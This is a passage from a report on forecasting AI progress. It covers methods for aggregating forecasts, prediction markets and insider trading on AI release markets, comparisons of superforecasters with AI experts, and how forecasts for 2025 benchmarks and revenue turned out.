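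Forecasters on an AI panel probably share a lot of evidence, because they follow the same leaderboards and announcements. Until the panel has enough resolved questions to estimate an extremizing exponent, the organizer should leave its forecasts unextremized or use an exponent only slightly above 1.

### Bias, noise and missing information

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates three causes of forecasting error. Suppose people predict whether two flips of a fair coin will both come up heads, which happens 25% of the time.

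Suppose forecasters are estimating the chance that a fair coin will land heads on both of two flips, which is 25%. Someone who learns the result of the first flip will say either 0% or 50%. These changes reflect real information, although only part of what determines the outcome. Someone who wrongly thinks that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% before either flip. This is bias, an error that consistently goes in one direction. Someone who mistakes the result of an unrelated flip for that of the first will also say 0% or 50%, but these changes are noise because they have nothing to do with the outcome.

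In the model, an event happens if a hidden quantity Z, with a variance of 1, is above zero. The forecaster bases a probability on an imperfect reading of it, X. Then:

- bias = average of X − average of Z;
- information = covariance of X and Z;
- noise = variance of X − covariance of X and Z.

A perfect forecaster would have an information value of 1 and no bias or noise. Satopää and colleagues estimated these values from Good Judgment Project forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. Superforecasters had 0.60 for information and 0.28 for noise, compared with 0.32 and 1.02 for untrained people working alone.

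The table shows how much each change improved individual members' forecasts, with Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale. The last three columns are the model's estimates, given as percentages of the earlier score, so they don't add up exactly to the observed improvement.

| Comparison | Brier scores | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained to trained individuals | 0.21 to 0.19 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
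| Trained individuals to trained teams | 0.19 to 0.14 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Trained teams to superforecasters | 0.14 to 0.08 | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |

Noise reduction was the largest part of every improvement, even the one from a training course designed to reduce bias, partly because the model counts overconfidence as noise. This fits the finding that training made forecasts less extreme more reliably than it corrected forecasts that were consistently too high or too low.

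Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, then used the model to see which errors different ways of combining forecasts correct. For untrained people working alone, averaging probabilities improved the Brier score by 0.07 by reducing noise, but also worsened it by about 0.02 because it pulled forecasts toward 50% and lost some information. Averaging on a probit scale, which is very similar to averaging log-odds, kept nearly all of the gain without this loss. For superforecasters, the choice of method made little difference, probably because most of their remaining disagreement was noise.

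Extremizing also reduced bias, but the reason may not apply to AI. Satopää and colleagues worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, and "yes" was the right answer only about 19% of the time. Most groups overestimated the probability of change, so moving a forecast of 30% closer to zero usually corrected the bias.

AI forecasters have often given too low a probability to new records. Extremizing a 30% forecast that should have been 60% moves it toward 0% and makes the error larger. An organizer can use past outcomes to estimate and correct this bias, but an AI panel's past outcomes may all come from one unusually fast or slow year.

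### Giving more weight to recent and accurate forecasts

Dana and colleagues measured what each step adds. They assigned 535 volunteers to a prediction market and asked them to state a probability with each order. They then combined these probabilities in increasingly complex ways, using settings taken from earlier tournament data, and compared the results with market prices on 113 geopolitical questions. The scores are on the 0-to-2 scale.

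| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple mean of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| Also weighted, mainly by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| Also extremized, with an exponent of 2 | 0.210 |
| Market prices | 0.227 |

Removing old forecasts and giving more weight to accurate forecasters produced nearly all of the improvement. Extremizing added little, although it might have added more if the researchers had applied it earlier.

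The weights strongly favored accurate forecasters. Dana and colleagues gave each person a weight from 0.1 to 1 based on past scores and raised it to the fourth power, so the best forecaster counted 10,000 times as much as the worst. Atanasov and colleagues gave the most accurate person on ordinary teams about 16 times the weight of a middling one.

Such weights are risky on a new AI panel, because one surprise release may have decided most of the resolved questions, and the weights would then mainly reward people who were right about that release. Weights based on a long record of geopolitical forecasts are less affected by luck, but using them assumes that the skill carries over to AI. A reasonable compromise is to cap each person's weight at two or three times the average until the panel has results from several periods.

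Recency is easier to apply. When METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview while the April survey was still open, an organizer could have improved the forecast by dropping every earlier answer or asking those people to answer again. It is also better to discard answers that predate a major event than to discard a fixed percentage of the oldest ones, because old answers are still useful in a quiet month, but even yesterday's may not be after a major release.

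### Teams and conformity

The Good Judgment Project's ordinary teams show that discussion can improve forecasts. In the comparison above, trained forecasters had a Brier score of 0.19 when they worked alone and 0.14 in teams. Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets* describes teams of up to 15 people. Members could see and question each other's forecasts, but each gave their own probability and didn't have to agree with the others. The project also warned them about groupthink and told them to take opposing arguments seriously, so these results may not apply to an ordinary committee.

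Satopää and colleagues distinguish informational influence, which spreads evidence between people, from normative influence, which makes people conform and so adds bias and noise.

Suppose three people forecast 10%, 20% and 50%, and the third has seen signs that the company is already testing the model. If the third person shows the others this evidence, the forecasts might move to 40%, 45% and 50%. If the third person instead gives in to the other two, who are more senior, the forecasts might become 10%, 15% and 15%. Both discussions end with less disagreement, so the final numbers don't show which one was useful.

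Discussion is more likely to be useful if the organizer collects private forecasts before anyone sees the group's answers. Members then exchange evidence and reasons, and privately forecast again. After the questions resolve, the organizer can compare the two sets of forecasts to see whether discussion helped.

Discussion among forecasters also affects how the organizer should combine their answers. Satopää and colleagues tested an algorithm designed to merge forecasters' separate evidence as well as reduce noise. It worked well for people who forecast alone, but did worse than a simple average taken on the probit scale when nearly everyone belonged to the same team. Teammates had already shared most of their evidence, and the algorithm treated some of their remaining noise as information. A simpler approach is to give everyone the same background material before they forecast and then average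 their answers.

Giving panelists background material works best for facts, such as release dates and past scores. If the material also recommends a doubling time, many panelists will probably use it, and averaging their forecasts won't remove the error if it is wrong.

### Markets, polls and small elite crowds

Atanasov and colleagues compared markets and team polls on 136 geopolitical questions in the last year of the ACE tournament. The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale, with the number of people in brackets.

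| Format | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 (404) | 0.173 (122) |
| Team poll | 0.203 (430) | 0.156 (139) |

The elite crowds scored 20% to 23% better, a clear difference. The polls scored 6% to 10% better than the markets, but this gap could be due to chance, and part of it came from extremizing the polls but not the market prices. When Atanasov and colleagues extremized the elite market's prices with an exponent of 1.32, its score improved from 0.173 to 0.161.

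Even a simple average of all the elite forecasts, which scored 0.166, beat the full algorithm for ordinary teams. Cutting the elite crowd by 80%, to two teams with 24 to 28 people in total, worsened the simple average's score by only 6%, to about 0.176. The elite forecasters' advantage came from better discrimination, while calibration was similar in both kinds of crowd.

These people had stood out among thousands over several years, and many had already worked together, so 25 newly recruited AI enthusiasts would not necessarily do as well. But an organizer who can find 25 to 40 proven forecasters will probably gain more by keeping them engaged than by adding several hundred unproven ones.

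Small crowds can be a problem in markets unless there is an automated market maker. The version in the tournament set the price of a "yes" contract, which paid $100 in play money, at

price = $100 × e^(Y/b) ÷ (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)),

where Y and N are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares bought, and b controls how slowly the price moves. With b set at 250, buying the first 100 "yes" shares raised the price from $50 to $59.87. This cost about $5,500, more than half of a trader's starting money, so moving the price by ten points required real conviction.

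In a randomized comparison on 147 questions, the market with this system scored 0.211, and the market where people traded only with each other scored 0.245. The second market did worst when few people traded on a question, which is likely for questions about obscure AI benchmarks.

Timing may also favor polls for AI questions. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* found that polls had their biggest advantage over markets at the start of long questions. Traders have little reason to tie up money for a year when other bets pay off next month, but poll organizers can ask everyone for a forecast at the start. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* notes that the study excluded superforecasters, so the polls' success didn't depend on them.

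An organizer can combine the two formats. In Dana and colleagues' experiment, averaging the market price with the traders' stated beliefs gave a score of 0.210, which was significantly better than the price alone and required only one extra question per order.

A prediction market that is well calibrated overall can still forecast AI progress poorly. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), the market operator's own report, gives an average calibration error of less than one percentage point across 1,141 markets. But traders can share a mistake on a single subject, as Manifold's did when they badly underestimated scores on FrontierMath Tier 4.

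### Inside knowledge about AI releases

Employees of an AI company may know when a model will come out long before the public does. They can profit from this by trading in a market, and their trades can move the price toward the right answer.

Some evidence suggests that people use confidential information to trade on prediction markets. The Information reported that several accounts on Polymarket, a public prediction market, bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13, 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. In February 2026, Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets.

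Unusual Whales, a financial analytics firm, flagged 77 suspicious positions connected to OpenAI events in 60 digital wallets. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, 13 wallets opened within 40 hours of the unveiling of OpenAI's browser bet $309,486 on its launch date.

Card Player reported that an account that won 22 of 23 bets on Google search results had earlier made more than $150,000 betting on the release of Gemini 3.0. People on social media alleged that the owner was a Google insider. *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), a report by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC), cites a US Justice Department notice about insider trading charges against a Google employee.

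Well-timed bets can also be lucky, and investigators who start with the winners will overlook people who bet just as boldly and lost. These reports therefore suggest that some traders had inside knowledge, but don't show how accurate release markets are overall or whether they beat a good poll.

Inside knowledge also tends to reach the price late. If insiders start trading 40 hours before a launch, the price could be nearly perfect for those 40 hours, but they are less than 0.5% of a one-year question's duration. Such a late improvement helps a journalist who wants to know what will happen this week but does little for someone who needed a forecast in January to plan for December.

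Insider trading might make early forecasts worse, since outsiders have less reason to trade if they expect to lose to insiders. Gizmodo reports that prediction markets initially seemed to welcome informed bets, but The Information found that more companies were extending their insider trading policies to cover these bets. If those policies work, prices will reflect less inside knowledge.

Atanasov and colleagues recount that Google stopped an internal prediction market project largely because the questions it most wanted answered were so sensitive that it feared breaking insider trading rules. If a panel on AI milestones includes company employees, its organizers should tell them not to use confidential information and let them skip questions about their employer.

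Panelists can still learn from public markets. If the price on a release date jumps without any public news, a trader may have private information, which is a good reason to ask the panel to forecast again. The jump could also come from a false rumor or one overconfident trader, so the new price shouldn't replace the panel's own forecast.

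## Whether general forecasting skill carries over to AI

An organizer who can afford only one kind of forecaster has to choose between superforecasters and AI specialists. The argument for superforecasters has two premises and a conclusion:

- Forecasting skill is general: people who forecast one subject well tend to forecast others well.
- Geopolitical tournaments identify people with this skill.
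- So people selected in those tournaments should forecast AI better than AI specialists do.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if general skill improves forecasts more than knowledge of AI does. A superforecaster could keep all of their skill when switching to AI and still forecast worse than a specialist who is less careful but knows which new methods are working.

### How far the skill reaches

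Tournaments identify skilled forecasters, who tend to stay accurate on later questions, as *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* also found. But those later questions were mostly about politics and economics, so the results show that the skill lasts but not whether it extends to other subjects.

There is some reason to think general forecasting skill carries over to AI. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that accurate forecasters tend to be good at other quantitative and logical problems, and suggest that their talent could be useful in other analytical work. But *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, concludes from earlier research that superforecasting ability in one domain doesn't necessarily transfer to others.

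General forecasting skill may carry over to AI only in part. Reasoning ability and careful habits probably carry over to any subject, but a sense of how often things change has to be learned for each one. Most people also pick up a rough understanding of politics from years of news and books. Until recently, few people outside the field had a similar understanding of AI.

### Have superforecasters beaten experts before?

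The evidence that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30% is weaker than many accounts suggest, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022). The figure comes from comparing a prediction market for analysts with the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm. That algorithm combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, gave more weight to accurate people, and moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. When both sides used prediction markets, they did about equally well, and a plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market, so the 30% mostly reflects how well the algorithm combined forecasts.

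The review originally described the winners as superforecasters. This was corrected after readers objected, and a representative of Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that the comparison had no group made up only of superforecasters.

The analysts may not have been experts on the subjects of the questions either. One reader pointed out that an analyst who specializes in the Horn of Africa could have been betting on the price of the ruble.

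Technicalities and colleagues found surprisingly few other direct comparisons of forecasters with experts. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. Only one, an unpublished study, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. The reviewers thought that expertise might matter more in machine learning, because predicting what larger models will be able to do requires understanding how scaling works. They were only 40% confident that organizers should therefore look beyond generalists to machine learning professionals who are keen to forecast.

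Warren Hatch of Good Judgment Inc. replied that organizers should combine superforecasters and experts wherever possible. His advice is sensible if they can afford both, but it leaves open how much weight to give each group when they disagree.

### Jacob Steinhardt's contests

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, tested forecasters on AI questions. In August 2021, his research group sponsored a contest on Hypermind, which pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 participants predicted what the best score on each of four AI benchmarks would be on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The table shows the first year's results.

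| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing what happens in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

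The results for MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The log-odds of that score then rose almost four times as much as the forecasters expected. They had predicted 52% for 2025, and AI systems almost reached that score three years early.

Luck played a large part in this. The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google language model, which raised it from about 7% to 50% in a paper released on the day the question resolved. If the paper had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

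#### Were specialists any better?

In 2021, machine learning researchers probably would not have predicted progress on the MATH benchmark better than the forecasters did. Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected a score above 50% by 2025, because he thought the problems were very hard for AI. He believed that the typical machine learning researcher expected even slower progress than he did, though he had no recorded forecasts to confirm this. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI systems could do.

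The contest may not have shown forecasters at their best. The prizes averaged about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's form limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast by Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, and the group didn't have to use that form. The 50.3% reached on MATH in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for the best score in 2026.

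#### The second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts, with his reasons, for the best MATH and MMLU scores as of June 2023. The best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. The Metaculus community's forecasts from the same day were similar and, by his assessment, slightly better.

Hypermind's forecasters had about a month longer. Their range for MATH included the result, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. While the MMLU question was still open, Steinhardt wrote that their median of 72.5% seemed too low, since combining two existing techniques should already give about 74%. A generalist who didn't follow the research would have struggled to make that calculation.

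Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters, and finally Hypermind. This ranking is weak evidence because it covers two benchmarks and Steinhardt was judging his own forecasts against the others. The tournament had also asked about 2024 rather than 2023, so he had to judge its forecasts partly by how well they agreed with newer ones from Metaculus.

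The difference between generalists and specialists still doesn't fully explain the results. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and its crowd did at least as well as a professor of machine learning. Steinhardt was surprised by progress in 2021 but forecast it well a year later, after he began writing down probabilities and listing ways scores could rise. He concluded that experts can forecast accurately with a little training and the right incentives.

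Informal opinions from AI researchers are much less reliable. Sarma and colleagues describe large surveys of these researchers. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date they gave for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. The median for the full automation of labor was 2116, although machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job. The time employers would take to adopt such machines may explain part of the gap, but rewording a question about the same milestone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

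### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a fairer comparison because superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions at about the same time. According to the institute's September 2025 announcement of the results, the 169 participants included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, though some earlier accounts reverse the two numbers. The experts came from several fields, so only some of them specialized in AI.

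By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
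| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave the actual outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If general forecasting skill carried over to AI, the superforecasters should have been more accurate than the experts.

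#### The reply that overall accuracy was equal

Defenders of superforecasters can point out that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was not statistically significant. It was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Both groups also did far better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

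The large lead over the public is good evidence that superforecasters keep some of their skill outside geopolitics. The tie with the experts is harder to interpret, because it combines AI questions with questions about climate technology and weapons. On climate, the superforecasters' median forecasts were more accurate than the experts'. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the experts expected 600,000, and the actual amount was 10,000.

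So the superforecasters could have tied overall while doing better on some subjects and worse on AI. Someone hiring a panel only for AI questions should give the AI results more weight than the overall result, while keeping in mind how few AI results there are.

#### Simple rules and medians

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. They did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that kept moving slowly in the same direction. Predicting no change would still have done very badly on the AI benchmarks.

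The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than their individual forecasts. It may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but it was no better than extending the trend. An organizer in 2022 would therefore have gained much more from combining people's forecasts than from choosing the right group.

### Two studies of AI and biology

The word "expert" can be misleading when a question involves both AI and another field. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. For one question, participants predicted when an AI system would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in virology experiments.

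Most participants in both groups expected AI to match a top team of virologists only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model could do so by April 2025, only months after the survey. The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems reached that level.

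Both groups' forecasts were clearly too slow, but this case doesn't test AI specialists. Nearly all the experts were chosen for their knowledge of biology, which helps them judge how hard the test is but not how quickly language models are improving.

In the second study, forecasters expected too much from AI. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. A randomly chosen half could use language models as well as the internet. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks.

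| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were the closest, and the biosecurity experts came between the two groups in the table. Superforecasters also made up 10 of the 15 most accurate people across 12 questions about the trial. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and the virologists' main mistake was greatly overestimating how well novices would do with the internet alone, which did not depend on AI. Their median forecasts for novices with and without language models differed by 10 percentage points, close to the superforecasters' 8. In the trial, the language models made no detectable difference.

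### Why superforecasters were too slow on AI

#### Too much weight on the status quo

In the 2022 tournament and the laboratory study, the superforecasters usually expected the less dramatic outcome. This made them more accurate about hydrogen, carbon capture and novices in a laboratory, but less accurate about AI benchmarks. The same tendency explains both their poor AI forecasts and their equal score overall.

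Geopolitical tournaments may reward forecasters for doubting that things will change. Change was the right answer to only about one in five of the Good Judgment Project questions that Satopää and colleagues analyzed. Someone selected on such questions has correctly learned to doubt change, but that habit can make their forecasts less accurate when the question is whether a benchmark record will be broken within two years.

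A bias learned from politics can't be the whole explanation, since the AI experts also underestimated progress, as did Steinhardt in 2021.

#### Too little knowledge of AI

The superforecasters did poorly partly because they lacked information. In the tournament's first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024. Minerva had scored 50% at about the time those forecasts were due, and the AI experts may have done better simply because they heard about it in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in later stages.

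Some specialists also have inside information, which can give them a large advantage. One person who took part in both the Hypermind contest and the tournament rightly skipped the MMLU questions because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

More information doesn't always bring superforecasters and specialists closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about long-run risks from AI. The superforecasters had heard the specialists' case, so a shortage of facts can't have been the only cause of the disagreement.

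The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so these results don't show whom to believe about those larger risks.

#### Few questions, all from one period

Dividing the experts' probability for each AI outcome by the superforecasters' gives a rough measure of how strongly that outcome supports the experts. The ratios for the four outcomes are 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' forecasts, which is strong evidence.

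But the outcomes were far from independent. MATH and the Olympiad both test mathematics, and better language models raised scores on all three benchmarks. The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that AI experts generally expected new capabilities somewhat earlier than other participants did. Their better forecasts may therefore come from a single belief that AI would progress quickly. If the four questions provide only as much evidence as one, the odds are about 3 to 1.

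All participants had also finished forecasting by October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Investment and public interest in AI then grew enormously. If progress had stalled instead, the superforecasters would have looked more accurate than the experts.

The unusual period doesn't explain all of the error. Steinhardt's forecasters had already underestimated the June 2022 results on MATH and MMLU, and in the survey by Williams and colleagues, most people in both groups predicted the virology test result years too late. Bad luck is a less convincing explanation when forecasts for AI tests missed in the same direction repeatedly from 2022 to 2025. These misses are stronger evidence that forecasters in general underestimated AI than that superforecasters are worse than specialists, because the comparison between those two groups rests on far fewer questions.

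#### Telling the explanations apart

None of these studies separates the effect of AI knowledge from that of forecasting skill, because most participants were chosen for one or the other. An organizer could separate the two by giving the same AI questions to four groups: people with both AI expertise and a forecasting record, people with only AI expertise, people with only a forecasting record, and people with neither. The organizer could then compare the groups' accuracy to see how much each quality adds.

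The organizer could also give a randomly chosen half of the superforecasters a short briefing on recent AI results, without any predictions. If the briefed half became as accurate as the specialists, the main problem was missing information. If they still underestimated AI progress, they were probably giving the status quo too much weight, and practice on resolved AI questions might help more than further reading.

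Until someone runs such a trial, the best candidates are people who know AI and have a good forecasting record. One reader of the 2022 review suggested using forecasting platforms not to beat the real experts but to identify them more reliably than a PhD does. Steinhardt's second-year results are a small example of what people with both AI knowledge and a good forecasting record can do.

### Superforecasters in 2026

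If superforecasters always leaned toward the status quo, they would still expect slower AI progress than experts do, and there were signs of this in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported few differences between the two groups on its panel, but where they disagreed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

By spring 2026, superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than experts did, reversing the earlier order. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Assuming a majority of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, the superforecasters' median date for that agreement was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Superforecasters also gave the earliest median date of any group, 2028, for AI systems beating superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment Inc.,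 which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes how the institute presented that result. It argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the full report gives a very different picture from the summary.

Over nine months, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact more than experts did. Panelists twice rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, which closed about half of the gap between the two groups.

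This fits the idea that superforecasters' habit of revising their views carries over to AI even if the accuracy of their first guesses doesn't. They may have started too low in 2022 because they knew little about the subject, then caught up as evidence accumulated. But the later project's expert panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists, so it isn't exactly comparable to the tournament's AI experts.

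An earlier forecast is also not necessarily a more accurate one. The survey's question about METR's 80% task time horizon at the end of 2026 will hardly help show which group is more accurate, because their medians were almost identical. The eight-hour question will be a better test because the groups' medians are two years apart. If a model reaches that level in 2027, both medians will have been too late, but the superforecasters' will have been closer.

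## How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

AI Digest's survey for 2025 had 11 questions, ten of which now have answers. The 421 respondents were volunteers, mostly people who followed AI Digest on X or read its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The results therefore show how well people who already expected fast progress could forecast a year of it. They are weaker evidence about how well AI researchers or skilled forecasters in general would do.

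### The 2025 results

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised some of the starting values in the table.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% in the survey, actually 45% | 62% | 82% |
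| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion in the survey, actually about $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Three of these values are corrections. The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains that the organizers had missed a US government test in which OpenAI's o1 scored 45% on Cybench. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%.

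The median benchmark forecasts were more accurate as a group than individually. Two were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. Measured in log-odds, respondents expected a gain of about 1.1 on both SWE-bench Verified (from 71.7%) and Cybench (from 35%). SWE-bench Verified actually gained about 0.5, roughly half the forecast, and Cybench about 2.1, almost twice the forecast. The average gain on the two was 1.3, close to the forecast of 1.1, but anyone who relied on either forecast alone would have been far off.

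Both starting values are open to dispute, since the organizers didn't accept o3's best-of-five score on SWE-bench Verified. The choice of starting values affects the size of the gains but not the errors in the final forecasts. In log-odds, the SWE-bench Verified forecast was about 0.5 too high and the Cybench forecast about 1.0 too low.

The respondents seem to have judged the general pace of progress reasonably well, but not which abilities would improve fastest. Some of their arguments about SWE-bench Verified were sensible, such as the argument that AI companies worked hard to raise their scores on it. Epoch AI is still slightly puzzled that scores stopped near 81%, because only 5% to 10% of the problems appear to be faulty and the models it tested had together solved 87% of the problems. The median forecast from a group like this is more useful for judging overall progress than for planning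 around one ability, such as hacking.

The combined FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck. The median forecast was about 30 percentage points too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. Roughly a third of respondents had answered before it, and their outdated forecasts offset the later overestimates. Dropping the early answers would have been the better policy, even though it would have made this forecast less accurate.

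#### Revenue, public concern and risk ratings

The revenue forecast was the furthest off, at barely half the actual figure. The outdated starting figure explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew about 4.8 times from the corrected starting value. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting about three times as many people to name technology as the country's top problem as actually did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasts of real-world effects were worse partly because respondents had less good data to extrapolate from.

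OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models were also hard to predict. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rose. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26 on the 0-to-1 scale, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. However, three questions are too few to show much about skill.

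Many people argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI's rules also called for a higher rating if a model gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and the respondents behind the 30% forecast underestimated how soon that would happen.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the seven numerical questions, an average of 77% of the ranges contained it, which suggests good calibration, but the share varied from 87% for SWE-bench Verified to 58% for revenue. All the revenue ranges were checked against the same surprising result, so the roughly 900 ranges amount to only seven tests of calibration, some of them related.

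### Timelines and the leaderboard

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 generally forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected such machines later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with longer timelines forecast the benchmarks slightly more accurately, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

One reason may be that people who agree about benchmarks can disagree about what they mean. Someone may expect AI to master every current programming test and still think that automating a programmer's job will take decades. The similar scores of the two groups are a good reason not to conclude that AI is on track for human-level intelligence in 2030, since the same results would fit a much later date about as well. AI Futures Project notes that a naive reading would lead to that conclusion, because respondents were about right on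 benchmarks and had a median timeline of 2030.

The leaderboard gives some evidence of individual skill. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence and made the January 2026 forecast of METR's time horizon, came third out of 413. Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th. Of the AI Futures Project's staff who shared their names, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. It would be surprising if so many people with a professional interest in AI forecasting placed this high by chance. However, staff could choose whether to share their names, and those who expected to do badly may have been less willing.

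When people answered also affected their ranking. Kokotajlo was eighth among the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement, so only seven of that group were in the top 40. If timing had made no difference, about 13 would have been. Cotra was one of the seven, which makes her third place more impressive.

A high rank doesn't mean that someone's forecasts were accurate. Cotra overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and predicted about $17 billion in revenue, but she ranked third because other people made larger errors. Scores ran from about −6 to 2, which suggests that the leaderboard is better for identifying very poor forecasts than for separating good forecasters from excellent ones.

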